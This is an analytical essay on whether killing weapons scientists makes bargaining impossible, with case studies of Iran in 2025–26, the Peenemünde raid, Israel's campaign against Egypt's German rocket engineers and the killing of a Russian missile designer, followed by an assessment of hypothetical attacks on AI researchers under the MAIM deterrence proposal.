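- Iran would not buy or develop nuclear weapons, and would at least dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision.
- The two sides would discuss enrichment, and Iran would keep its nuclear program as it was until they reached a final deal.
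- The final deal would set a schedule for ending all sanctions, and a binding Security Council resolution would endorse it.

The memorandum doesn't mention scientists, universities or research. The omission is surprising on Iran's side, because the law of July 2025 had made the security of nuclear scientists a condition for readmitting inspectors. Perhaps Tehran thought a general promise not to use force would cover them. But such a promise fully protects a scientist only if it binds Israel and rules out covert killings as well as air strikes. The text refers to the two countries' "allies in the current war," but Israel did not sign it.

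In the memorandum, the United States demanded far less than the Israeli source's list of targets would suggest. It asked Iran to give up weapons and dilute uranium, and it left enrichment open for discussion. It did not ask Iran to close nuclear engineering departments, dismiss staff or hand over archives, so Iran could not protect its universities by meeting a demand. By Schelling's standard of connectedness, the campus strikes were poorly connected to what the United States sought in negotiations. The United States might also have left out research for a practical reason, since inspectors can check uranium far more easily.

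Technical talks in Switzerland soon set up four working groups, including one on nuclear issues, according to China Daily's *Iran, US peace talks advance with progress* (2026). By then the two sides were also accusing each other over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which used to carry about a fifth of the world's oil. They attacked each other again, and RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* cites a US official as saying that they had agreed to stop and meet. The 60-day deadline for a final deal passed on 17 August without one. The memorandum failed mainly because of the dispute over Hormuz, not because of the treatment of scientists.

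### Where the talks stood in early December 2026

By then Washington had reimposed a naval blockade, Iran was trying to control traffic through the strait, and the two sides had been deadlocked for months. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported on 1 December that Qatar was still passing messages and hoped for a breakthrough. Trump had lost interest in reviving the June deal on its original terms and preferred economic pressure. Washington had also offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program, according to Open Magazine's *US-Iran Talks Continue as JD Vance Pushes for a New Ceasefire* (2026). Iran had already hanged a scientist as an informer, so the reward probably gave its security services another reason to keep the surviving scientists away from foreigners.

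According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), Trump said in November that he had not cared much about regime change and wanted a lasting deal that kept Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. This sounds like a limited aim of permanent denial, though in March he had claimed regime change as an achievement. Also in November, American and Israeli officials were discussing a new offensive, according to a CBS News report cited in JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026).

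On 4 December Pezeshkian said that Iran had been attacked three times while negotiating but was still willing to talk. Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*, a Vietnamese report on his speech, lists compensation for war damage and a guarantee against renewed attacks among Iran's conditions. The next day Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations and said Iran wanted an end to the war and conditions that would prevent further attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). None of these reported conditions specifically mentioned scientists, so their safety would depend on the general guarantee.

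The two sides were not hopelessly far apart on uranium. Araghchi had said in November that Iran must keep its enriched uranium inside the country, and the memorandum allowed this because Iran would dilute the material on site. The guarantee was harder to agree on, because a promise from Trump would not bind Israel. In late November Israel's defense minister, Israel Katz, accused Iran of developing chemical weapons, without giving details, and said Israel would not allow it. Iran dismissed the charge as propaganda, and Araghchi accused Israel of trying to drag the United States back into the war. An Israeli attack over chemical weapons could hit Iranian laboratories and scientists even if Iran had kept every nuclear promise in the memorandum.

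## Attacks on weapons scientists in Germany, Egypt and Russia

In the earlier worked example, a killing was either strong evidence of unlimited aims or no evidence at all, depending on how often governments with limited aims kill scientists. The killings in Iran can't be used to estimate that rate, even though Iran's leaders kept negotiating afterward, because observers disagree about what Israel wanted. Three other campaigns are more useful because there is separate evidence of the attacker's aims. Britain bombed German rocket engineers in their homes during a war that the Allies meant to fight until Germany surrendered. Israel threatened and attacked German engineers who were building rockets for Egypt, then accepted an outcome that left Egypt's government in place. Ukraine reportedly killed a designer of Russian cruise missiles while fighting off an invasion.

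### The British raid on Peenemünde

In the 1930s the German army began developing large rockets and built a research station for them at Peenemünde, on an island in the Baltic. The station's main project was the A-4, later known as the V-2, which could carry a warhead of just under a ton about 200 miles. Its first successful flight was on 3 October 1942. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history of the war, says Britain knew almost nothing about this work until well into 1943.

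That spring the government asked Duncan Sandys, a junior minister, to find out whether the rocket existed. His experts did not know what fuel it used, so they overestimated its size. In May they thought it might weigh 70 tons and carry a warhead of up to ten tons. The real rocket weighed less than 13 tons. From the experts' figures, officials calculated that one rocket an hour falling on London for a month might in theory kill 108,000 people. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, found such a huge weapon so implausible that he suspected a German hoax. But on 29 June a cabinet committee decided to bomb Peenemünde as soon as the nights were long enough to cover the aircraft.

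Almost 600 bombers carried out the raid on the night of 17 August 1943. Military Intelligence Museum's *1943 Operation Hydra* lists the factory area, the research center and the living quarters of the scientific and technical staff as the three target zones. Defense Media Network's *Operations Crossbow and Hydra* quotes a history of the rocket team by Frederick Ordway and Mitchell Sharpe, who call killing or incapacitating as many of these people as possible one of the raid's major objectives. John Searby, who directed the bombing from the air, gave this objective less weight, describing the deaths of scientific workers as "a kind of bonus" in an account published by The National Archives in London. But the first wave of bombers had orders to hit the housing, which is better evidence of the planners' aims than Searby's later description.

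The bombs killed about 735 people, most of whom had nothing to do with designing rockets. Some of the first target markers fell in the wrong place, which led many bombers to hit a camp where foreign laborers were trapped in barracks or behind barbed wire. An unsigned account on the military history site Weapons and Warfare puts their deaths at 500 to 600, citing Walter Dornberger, the officer in charge of the rocket program. The University of Florida's *Operation Hydra* estimates from memorial plaques in the local cemetery that about 180 Germans died. Only two were important members of the rocket team, the engine specialist Walter Thiel and a chief engineer named Walther. Thiel's family died with him in their shelter.

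| Account | Technical staff killed | Delay to the rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Searby, who directed the raid | 250 "scientific workers" | Six months |
| Military Intelligence Museum | A significant number, but not the leading figures | About two months |
| Defense Media Network | Two important people | About six weeks |

Searby's figure is almost certainly too high, because it exceeds the total number of Germans who died, including women doing labor service and members of the engineers' families. Most postwar writers estimate the delay at weeks rather than six months.

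Even the shorter estimates are hard to check, because the rocket was late for several reasons. The Germans had hoped to start bombarding Britain around the end of 1943, but the first V-2 did not hit a target until September 1944. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons* also attributes the delay to the failure of the original production plan and the accidental destruction of a launching-vehicle factory in a raid on Hamburg. Then trials with live warheads showed that many rockets broke up before reaching the ground, and the engineers took months to trace this to a weak hull. That fault would have delayed the rocket even without the raid on Peenemünde, so some of the time the Germans lost to that raid may not have delayed the first attacks.

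Thiel was also killed late, ten months after his engine had powered a successful flight. By then, the remaining problems were mostly in other parts of the rocket and in mass production. Tobey argues that a mature program depends more on engineers and technicians than on its famous names, and that applies here. The raid hit the place where many of these workers lived, but most had shelters and survived.

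### What the Germans could learn from the raid

The Mittelbau-Dora Memorial's *The Bombing of Peenemünde* says the attack showed the Germans that the site's factories were vulnerable to bombers, and that within days they decided to move production underground. They chose tunnels in the Harz mountains of central Germany, where the first rockets came off the line in January 1944. Hitler also ordered most test launches moved farther east, and the SS, which had been trying to gain control of the program, provided a site in occupied Poland.

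The move underground made the program harder to attack. In the National WWII Museum's interview *Wernher von Braun and the Nazi Rocket Program* (2019), the historian Michael Neufeld says the Allies found the underground plant hard to bomb. After June 2025, Iran similarly moved its scientists into hiding and extended a tunnel site near Natanz. In both cases, the attack gave the defenders a reason to put what remained out of reach, which limits what later attacks can do.

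Concentration camp prisoners did much of the work in the tunnels. Neufeld attributes at least 10,000 of their deaths to the V-2, about twice as many people as the weapon itself killed. The program was already using prisoners at Peenemünde before the raid, which killed 18 of them, so the British did not cause the Germans to adopt slave labor. But moving assembly underground gave the SS more influence over the program and worsened the prisoners' conditions.

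The German government could learn almost nothing from the raid about what the Allies ultimately wanted. President Roosevelt, with Churchill beside him, had already announced in January 1943 that they would accept only unconditional surrender, which is an unlimited aim by the definition used here. In Schelling's terms the raid was brute force, because Britain had not asked Germany to give up its rockets, and giving them up would not have stopped the bombing.

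If a German official in August 1943 already thought it 95 percent likely that the Allies had unlimited aims, the Peenemünde raid would raise his estimate to about 99 percent, using the rates in the first row of the worked example. That change is too small to affect any decision. The raid shows that governments with unlimited aims kill scientists, but it cannot show that governments with limited aims spare them.

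The Allies wanted to defeat the German government but acquire its knowledge of rockets for themselves. Wernher von Braun, the station's technical director, survived the bombing in August 1943 and surrendered in May 1945. He later helped launch the first American satellite and design the rocket that sent astronauts to the Moon. According to Neufeld, at least 1,000 German and Austrian specialists had come to the United States under the Paperclip program by the 1960s, and only about a fifth of them belonged to von Braun's group. The Soviet Union and France also recruited German rocket engineers.

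So an engineer the British had tried to kill could be working for their American allies two or three years later. The British had objected to whom he worked for, and that objection ended when Germany surrendered. An attack on experts is therefore poor evidence that the attacker wants their knowledge gone forever, even when the attacker's aims towards their government are unlimited. To deny that knowledge permanently, the Allies would have had to keep these men from working on rockets at all, or at least from building them for anyone else.

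### Israel's campaign against Egypt's German engineers

Some of Germany's rocket specialists found work in Egypt, which depended on foreigners to design the long-range rockets that President Gamal Abdel Nasser wanted. The Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic* describes how a group of Germans visited in April 1960, and three of its leaders moved there in late 1961 and recruited about 35 experienced scientists and technicians. Egypt paid them very high salaries, gave them luxurious housing and kept their work separate from the rest of the army. Heinz Krug, another member, stayed in Germany and ran a company that served as the group's European front.

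Egypt was a very different target from Germany in 1943 or Iran in 2025. Its rocket program depended on a few dozen foreign experts, hired because Egypt lacked enough of its own. The secrecy that separated the Germans from most of the army may also have limited how much Egyptians could learn from them. Making most of these men leave would do far more damage than killing eleven people in a program with many trained staff.

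On 16 August 1962 Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, took a copied document from Egyptian intelligence mail to Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion. Israel then began the campaign that later writers call Operation Damocles. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Roger Howard's history *Operation Damocles*, the campaign included letter bombs, break-ins and assassinations. Krug disappeared from Munich that September, and most later accounts hold that Israeli agents abducted him. Someone fired a pistol at a West German professor who was researching electronics for Egypt.

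Israel did not publicly claim the attacks, but it made clear to the engineers and the West German government that it wanted the engineers to stop working for Egypt. Alongside the violence, according to Publishers Weekly, Israelis appealed to officials in Bonn, then the West German capital, to warn the scientists. An engineer who wanted to be safe knew he had to quit, and he could do so without Nasser's permission.

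Swiss police arrested two Mossad agents, the Israeli Joseph Ben-Gal and the Austrian Otto Joklik, for threatening the daughter of Goercke, one of the three leaders. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* says that the publicity caused a scandal and endangered efforts to improve relations between Israel and West Germany. After the arrests, Ben-Gurion halted the operation, and Harel resigned in 1963.

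Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* describes Harel as vehemently anti-German, while Ben-Gurion wanted good relations with West Germany. Harel was also unusually powerful because he oversaw both the Mossad and Israel's domestic security service. An Egyptian official who tried to infer Israel's aims from the letter bombs would therefore have learned what Harel wanted, and Ben-Gurion was about to overrule him. A security service's methods are weaker evidence of what its government would accept when the service has more freedom to choose them.

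Harel may also have misjudged the danger. His successor, Meir Amit, claimed that Harel had overestimated the threat from Egypt's missiles. Amit was new to the job and may have wanted to distance himself from the scandal, but British experts had made a similar error in 1943, when they estimated a one-ton German warhead at up to ten tons. Governments usually know little about a secret weapons program when they decide to attack its scientists. If they tend to fear the worst, even a government with modest aims can decide that killing is justified, and the people it attacks may wrongly infer that its aims are much larger.

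### The offer of work at home

Israel got most of what it wanted through West Germany. Ronen Bergman, a historian of Israeli intelligence quoted by Jewish Virtual Library, says the Israelis told the West German government about the Egyptian rocket factory, and the Germans offered the scientists jobs in Germany. Nearly all accepted, "perhaps in fear for their lives," and Egypt abandoned the project.

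Bergman's "perhaps" is warranted because the engineers received threats and job offers in the same few years, and the effects can't be cleanly separated. The two may have worked together. Suppose that staying in Egypt is worth 10 units to an engineer because of the pay, a job at home is worth 7, and going home without a job is worth nothing. Without threats, he stays even if he has the offer. With threats but no offer, he leaves only if his fear of being attacked outweighs the full 10 units. With both, he leaves once that fear exceeds 3. In this example, a credible job offer reduces the violence needed to move him, and a government willing to pay more might need none.

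The engineers also had some reason to believe that leaving would make them safe. They were foreigners in Egypt, so going home would visibly end their part in the program. An Israeli agent could check that a man was working in Germany much more easily than he could check whether an Iranian professor had stopped advising SPND. Their government also wanted them back. It could offer them work, and it had a diplomatic interest in preventing further attacks in Germany.

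The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune presents the Egyptian campaign as a forerunner of Israel's confrontation with Iran. The threats were similar, but the people under threat in Egypt had somewhere to go, while no friendly country was offering an Iranian physicist a post in 2025.

Nasser's government was not a party to this settlement. It lost its experts because they and Bonn made an arrangement that Israel could accept, and there is no sign that Israel asked Cairo for a concession or promised it anything, so it is hard to say what Egypt's leaders concluded about Israel's aims. They could see that Israel stopped attacking the Germans while Nasser was still in power, which fits a wish to deny Egypt these rockets better than a wish to overthrow him. But Israel had no easy way to overthrow him by attacking engineers, so its restraint is weaker evidence of limited aims than it would have been if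 Israel had been strong enough to go further.

Egypt and Israel fought again in 1967 and 1973, and in 1979 they signed a peace treaty that has lasted. The campaign of the early 1960s evidently had not convinced Egypt's later leaders that Israel would accept no bargain. This is weak evidence of how Nasser saw the campaign, because the treaty came sixteen years, two wars and a change of president later. It is also weak because most of the victims' colleagues were Germans, whom few Egyptians would have mourned as national martyrs.

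Even so, Egypt is the clearest example among the three cases of an attacker with limited aims using violence against scientists outside open war. It shows that such attackers sometimes do this, but one case cannot show whether the rate is closer to 0.1 or to 0.6, the lowest and highest rates in the worked example. Jordan and Whitlark's data do not resolve this either, because many of their Egyptian instances may belong to this one campaign.

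The Egyptian case also doesn't show that the violence was needed. If Amit was right, the rockets were less dangerous than Harel feared and might have failed on their own. The job offers alone might also have been enough for some of the engineers. But Bonn might have made the offers less readily if the attacks had not made the engineers a public embarrassment. The arrests that ended Harel's campaign may also have helped bring about the settlement, which achieved the campaign's purpose.

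### The killing of a Russian missile designer

Ukraine has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022. On 10 December 2024 a gunman reportedly killed Mikhail Shatsky just outside Moscow. RFE/RL described him as a deputy chief designer at the Mars Design Bureau, which makes onboard guidance systems for Russia's military and aerospace industries, but cautioned that nobody had independently verified the reports identifying him as the victim. Fornusek (2024), in *Ukraine's intelligence kills Russian engineer who was modernizing missiles, source claims*, cites a source in Ukraine's defense forces who thought the country's military intelligence agency was probably behind the killing.

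*Russian Defence Ministry software designer involved in developing new drones was killed* (Romanenko, 2024) attributes the attack to the same agency, citing Russian social media, a Russian news site and sources in Ukraine's security services. The Ukrainian accounts agree, but they may rely on the same few anonymous officials. SOFX's *Russian missile scientist assassinated by Ukraine forces in Moscow* (2024) goes further, saying that military intelligence claimed responsibility and called Shatsky a legitimate target. The better-established outlets quote no such public claim, so it is safer to say that Ukrainian officials took credit in private.

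The purpose they gave concerned a specific weapon. Shatsky headed the bureau's software department and reportedly oversaw work to upgrade the Kh-59 cruise missile into the newer Kh-69. Daryo's *Russian missile scientist is gunned down in Moscow* (2024) reports that Russia had used a Kh-69 against a power station in the Kyiv region that April, and that Shatsky had also worked on new drones. By Schelling's standard, the attack was closely connected to the quarrel, because the victim was improving missiles that Russia was firing at the attacker's cities.

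There is no public evidence that his death slowed Russia's missile program. The Kh-69 was already in use, and a factory can keep making a missile without its designer once the design is finished. Losing him would matter more for developing the next version, fixing faults and adapting the guidance software as Ukraine changed its defenses. Daryo notes that he also taught at the Moscow Aviation Institute, in a department that works closely with the Mars bureau. That department supplies the bureau with younger engineers, some of whom he had presumably trained. They lost a teacher and a manager when he died, but the department stayed open.

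Moscow said very little about the killing. Police refused to comment, and Daryo reports that the Russian television channel REN TV described only the shooting of an unnamed middle-aged man in a forest. SOFX wrote that state media and the authorities had yet to comment on reports that the victim was Shatsky. Iran, by contrast, held public funerals for its scientists and named the culprits within a day or two. Russia may have stayed quiet to avoid admitting that an enemy had reached a weapons designer near its capital, or confirming what he worked on. Either way, its silence is not evidence of how it judged Ukraine's aims, and it left Russian officials free to ignore the killing in any later negotiation.

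The killing gave Russian officials little reason to change their minds about Ukraine. They had been saying since 2022 that the West wanted Russia's strategic defeat, and Ukraine had been killing Russian soldiers and striking Russian bases for almost three years. In wartime, a government with limited aims has as much reason to kill a missile designer as one with unlimited aims, since both want to be hit by fewer missiles. If both are equally likely to do it, the killing doesn't change the estimated probability that the attacker's aims are unlimited, as in the last row of the worked example. Ukraine's aims were also limited in practice, because it was trying to recover its territory from a much larger, nuclear-armed state whose government it had no means of destroying.

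Shatsky's killing did not prevent Russian and Ukrainian delegations from meeting in Istanbul five months later, in May 2025, for their first direct peace talks in more than three years. The main disputes were over territory, a ceasefire and Ukraine's future security, and they would have been just as hard to settle if he had lived. A lasting peace would still have to deal with the problem Iran faces, because a ceasefire that stops missiles and artillery does not necessarily stop intelligence services from killing people. Ukraine could promise to end such operations, but Russia would have trouble checking that it had, especially if Ukraine had never publicly admitted to them.

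## Whether attacking AI researchers would rule out a bargain

Britain, Israel and Ukraine attacked people who were designing weapons. AI researchers mostly work for private companies on products with many civilian uses. No government is confirmed to have killed one to slow a rival's progress in AI, so the claim that such an attack would rule out any bargain is a prediction. It depends on what states would want from each other in a contest over AI. MAIM is the most detailed proposal for how states might threaten each other's AI projects.

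### What MAIM would attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they expect that a state which had it alone could dominate the others. Rivals would therefore sabotage a state's project before it got that far. *Superintelligence Strategy* arranges the rivals' options as a ladder from mild to severe.

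| Rung | What the attacker does | Where people come in |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out how far a rival's project has got | Spies watch the staff |
| Covert sabotage | Quietly spoils the training of an AI model | Insiders, some of them blackmailed, may do the tampering |
| Overt cyberattack | Disrupts data centers or their power supply | Not a target |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centers | Not a target, though a strike could kill workers |
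| Broader hostilities | Threatens things unrelated to AI | Not singled out |

Most of the ladder concerns hardware, because training a model takes a long computation in buildings full of specialized chips. Blackmailing an insider would count as scientist targeting under Jordan and Whitlark's definition, which includes threats. But no rung involves injuring or killing researchers.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Delaney lists what China might do to stop an American project, drawing partly on his own thinking. He ranks frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers as more severe than unattributed sabotage and less severe than missile strikes on data centers, and he thinks the more severe actions are much less likely. He doesn't expect such attacks to end diplomacy. He argues that a China worried enough to attack would probably also accept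 limits on its own AI, which would make a joint slowdown easier for Washington to accept. He sees about a 25 percent chance that attacks or threats of this kind will slow AI development by at least six months.

Critics of MAIM have questioned how long the effects of sabotage would last. According to *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developers whose training run is sabotaged can go back to the last good saved version, so they lose time but keep the project. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects and both kept going, though the sample is small. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a state can rebuild a destroyed data center or train its models elsewhere, and that work on algorithms depends less and less on any one site.

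Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that most laboratories have lax security and that powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years. Neither they nor MIRI discuss attacks on staff. But if a state's experts can put replacement hardware to use, an attacker who wanted lasting damage would have a reason to consider attacking the experts next. Hendrycks and Khoja also compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear development. They wrote this in September 2025, soon after Israel killed Iranian scientists in a war that the United States joined.

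The aim they describe is limited. They hope to delay destabilizing superintelligence projects for some years, until states can move to a verifiable arrangement. Above all, they want to deter what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.

### The argument step by step

The argument that attacks on researchers would put an end to bargaining runs as follows:

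1. A state's AI capability rests on the knowledge of a few people.
2. Nobody can undo their deaths, whereas a state can rebuild a data center.
3. Only an attacker that wants to deny the capability permanently would kill them.
4. A target that believes this gains nothing by conceding.
5. So no bargain is possible.

Killings are irreversible, but here too an attacker can still spare the survivors. The rest of the argument depends on how much know-how is lost when a researcher dies, and on who else might find the killing useful.

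Rehman (2025), a political scientist at the American research organization RAND, warns in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* that states may come to see leading AI developers as legitimate targets, and that a desperate rival might try to abduct or harm researchers based in the United States whatever they were working on. He adds that American officials might have to reconsider such methods themselves if a rival were clearly ahead in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. In both scenarios, the attacker acts because it is losing a race, so it might stop if it caught up or if the leader agreed to slow down.

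### Where AI know-how is kept

Researchers publish some of the knowledge behind a leading AI model in papers, and companies hold more of it in code and records of past experiments. The finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy can run on suitable hardware. The rest is tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running or why a long training run is going wrong.

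Killing a researcher removes only that person's tacit knowledge. Colleagues keep the papers, the code and the weights, and can resume from a saved version, as they could after sabotage. A finished model also works without its designers, much as Russia could go on firing the Kh-69 missile after Shatsky's death. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A thief with the weights could use the model without the people who made it, though making the next model would be harder.

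The best evidence that a few people matter is how small the teams are. Frazier (2025), in *Is It Time for an AI Expert Protection Program?*, cites Hoover Institution research finding that about a quarter of the researchers behind the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent time at American academic institutions. He puts the team at only about 200 people and infers that the United States could have delayed DeepSeek by keeping those 50 or so from going home, a tactic he says he does not endorse. The inference is shaky, because time at an American institution doesn't make someone indispensable, and the other 150 or so had apparently learned the work without it.

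Frazier also points to researchers' pay. According to OpenAI's chief executive, Meta offered many OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Such offers show that companies value some researchers highly, but a company may be paying to get results a few months before a competitor, or to take a researcher away from that competitor. So an outsider can't tell from the size of an offer how long a replacement would take to learn the job.

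Individuals probably matter most where a field is new to a country. Rehman describes how Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist, founded China's missile and space programs after the United States falsely accused him of spying and expelled him in 1955. Very few people in China could have done that at the time. By contrast, Rehman cites an estimate that Chinese universities now produce about half of the world's top AI researchers and American universities about 18 percent. Killing ten researchers would leave nearly all of them in place, though it might remove most of the people who had run a particular company's largest training runs.

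AI systems also do some of the research now. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this assistance from fully autonomous research, which they say most leading AI companies are planning for. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, who expected that if a decade of research took a year or a month, the rate of progress would be very different.

AI companies have an interest in making the replacement of researchers by AI sound near, and their plans are not evidence of how much of a researcher's work AI can already do. MIRI expects AI's speedup of research to grow smoothly, so there may be no clear date on which human researchers stop mattering.

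Partial automation could make a laboratory more dependent on the few people who choose its problems and judge the answers. If AI systems later take over those tasks too, the staff will matter less than the chips and model weights, and killing researchers would barely slow the work. MAIM's main red line is fully autonomous AI research, so attacks on researchers would do the least damage to a project that had already crossed it.

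### What an attacker would gain

If researchers are hard to replace, killing them delays their work, and an attacker with limited aims may want that delay as much as one with unlimited aims. Even a short delay can be valuable in an AI race. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, so an attack that set back the leading American laboratory by six months would have closed the gap. A government might do that to avoid being dominated, or to gain time to negotiate a treaty, without wanting to deny its rival AI forever.

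If researchers are easy to replace, killing them gains little time. An attacker that does it anyway is more likely to be acting out of hostility or revenge, or trying to end a negotiation. It is unlikely to be seeking permanent denial, because it would know that the killings could not achieve it.

The argument therefore has a problem with its first step, which assumes that a few people hold the knowledge. Attackers with limited aims also have the most reason to kill those people when this is true. The earlier worked example can show how much this matters. In it, the target initially puts the probability of unlimited aims at 0.4 and refuses to concede once that probability rises above 0.7. The rates below are invented.

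| Situation | Rate at which limited attackers kill researchers | Rate at which unlimited attackers do | Estimate of unlimited aims after a killing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers are hard to replace | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.47 | Concede |
| Researchers are easy to replace | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.77 | Refuse |
| Easy to replace, but a killing frightens others into leaving | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.57 | Concede |

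Attacks are rare when researchers are easy to replace, but any attack that happens is strong evidence of hostility. The last row accounts for intimidation. Frazier imagines an attack on a handful of AI experts at a party, after which others might leave the field, move to a country that protected them better, or think twice about going to work. A government with limited aims might hope for this too, so an attack is again weaker evidence of hostility.

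An attacker that only wants to slow a rival usually has less violent ways to do it, such as restricting its supply of chips or hiring away its specialists. Rehman's proposals for targeting an adversary's talent are mostly about hiring. He estimates that more than 100,000 information technology specialists left Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and he regrets that most settled in neighboring countries because Europe and the United States were unwilling to give them visas. An engineer who emigrates weakens the rival and strengthens the country that takes him in. Israel had a similar success when West Germany offered jobs to Egypt's rocket engineers.

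The argument is strongest when the attacker had other ways to slow its rival. The United States could probably slow a Chinese project by restricting chips and offering visas, so if it killed researchers, Beijing would have good reason to ask why delay had not been enough. But not every state has these alternatives. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. A government with so few options could kill researchers out of desperation. That would show fear rather than a refusal to bargain, as Tobey noted about the killings in Iran.

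Attackers with unlimited aims don't always kill when they can. Rehman recounts how an American agent attended a lecture in Zurich in December 1944 by Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's nuclear program, with orders to shoot him if he gave any sign that the program was succeeding. Heisenberg gave none and sounded resigned to defeat, so the agent let him live. The Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, but their decision whether to kill him still depended on how close Germany was to a bomb. They later learned that bureaucracy and scientific weaknesses had kept the program nowhere near one, so killing Heisenberg would have changed little.

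### What the target could still gain by conceding

An attacker that wants to deny its rival a technology permanently may still leave room for a deal, as the United States and Britain did with Libya in 2003. If a state kills researchers so that its rival never gets superintelligence, and would stop once the rival gave up pursuing it, the rival gains by conceding. The argument that such attacks rule out a bargain depends on treating permanent denial as if it were an unlimited aim.

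The value of what a target would give up could be a better reason for it to refuse. MIRI observes that the stakes in *Superintelligence Strategy* are total, with lasting dominance on one side and subjugation or destruction on the other. In the worked example, an end to the attacks was worth 10 units. If the target values superintelligence at 12, it will refuse even when it is certain that the attacks would stop. The bargain would then fail with any kind of attack, including a cyberattack that killed nobody.

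A limit on both sides makes a deal possible again. Suppose the target loses only 4 by giving up superintelligence if the rival gives it up too. If the rival keeps its word, the target has a net gain of 6. If the rival has unlimited aims and cheats, the attacks continue and the target, having given up superintelligence alone, loses 12. If *q* is the probability that the rival's aims are unlimited, conceding is worth 6(1 − *q*) − 12*q* to the target, which is positive only when *q* is below one third.

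That threshold is much lower than the 0.7 in the original example. A killing that raised the estimate from 0.25 to 0.4 would make the target refuse this deal, but would not have changed its decision in the original example. So attacks on AI researchers could ruin a bargain more easily than the attacks on Iran's scientists did, even if they were no stronger as evidence of the rival's aims, because trusting the wrong rival would do more harm.

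The target's promises would also be hard to trust. Delaney thinks China would not trust the United States to respect Chinese sovereignty once AI gave the United States a decisive military advantage. He considers whether Washington could write into its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that any promise made beforehand would bind a state that no longer had to fear international pressure. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, and it would exist even if no state had attacked anyone.

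Public anger could also stop a deal. Delaney expects that some Americans would call any concession to Chinese sabotage weak, and he worries that people who favor confrontation would prevail. Killing researchers would help that side more than damaging a cooling system would. Abrahms found in his work on terrorism that people tend to assume a group with extreme methods has extreme goals. Even a government that correctly judged its attacker's aims to be limited might be unable to say so to voters.

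### Private staff on both sides

Iran's weapons scientists worked for the state, or for universities that the state had drawn into its program. Frazier points out that AI experts generally work for private companies on both commercial and defense products. This would make an attack harder to interpret. When Ukraine reportedly killed a designer of missiles that Russia was firing at its cities, the connection to the war was clear. If a state killed someone whose model both wrote software for banks and analyzed images for an army, the victim's government could not easily tell which use the attacker objected to. By Schelling's standard, the killing would be poorly connected to any demand unless the attacker explained its reasons, which would mean admitting to the killing. The law on attacking scientists is also harder to apply to AI experts than to staff of SPND.

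AI researchers at private companies can quit more easily than an Iranian physicist in a safe house, since other employers want them. An attacker could offer them safety in return for quitting, as Israel in effect did with the German scientists in Egypt. But the company could hire replacements, and the attacker would have to repeat its threat to each one. A new recruit might also doubt that the attacker could tell which of his projects he had given up.

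The victims would also come from many countries. Rehman reports that about 69 percent of Silicon Valley's technology workers are foreign-born, with 26 percent from India and 16 percent from China. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an American superintelligence project would need many Chinese nationals. A Chinese attack on such a project could therefore kill Chinese citizens, and any attack on it could draw in India or another government outside the dispute. Attackers with limited aims and those with unlimited aims would both have to weigh this, but it should matter more to a government that expects to live with its neighbors afterwards.

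An attack might also make a government suspect its own foreign staff of passing on names and addresses. If the government then purged them, the purge could do more damage than the killing itself. Rehman already wants researchers born in Russia or China to go through a very strict naturalization and security process before working in the United States, although he opposes racial profiling and calls Qian's expulsion counterproductive.

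American and Chinese intelligence services could each reach the other country's researchers, whereas Iran's could never reach Israeli scientists as easily as Israel's could reach Iranian ones. Both the United States and China have many prominent researchers, whose names appear on their papers, and this shared exposure could deter attacks. Suppose that a government values killing a rival's researchers at 2 units and would lose 3 if its own were killed in return. It gains from attacking only if the chance of retaliation is below two thirds. The two governments could also promise to leave each other's researchers alone, and either could punish a breach. Unlike Fearon's gunslingers, a state would survive the other's first attack, so repeated dealings can help both sides keep the promise.

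To retaliate this way, the victim has to know who attacked. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's habits well enough to make attacks very hard to attribute. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage deters a project no matter who the saboteur would be. That may be true of deterrence, but a government that wants attacks to end has to know whom to bargain with.

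### Checking a deal and protecting the researchers

An agreement on AI might depend less on interviews with scientists than an agreement on nuclear weaponization would, because data centers are large and inspectors can count chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections run by AI systems, and Hendrycks and Khoja also mention technology that verifies where chips are. Neither method requires a government to name its researchers, so a state that had lost researchers could still accept both.

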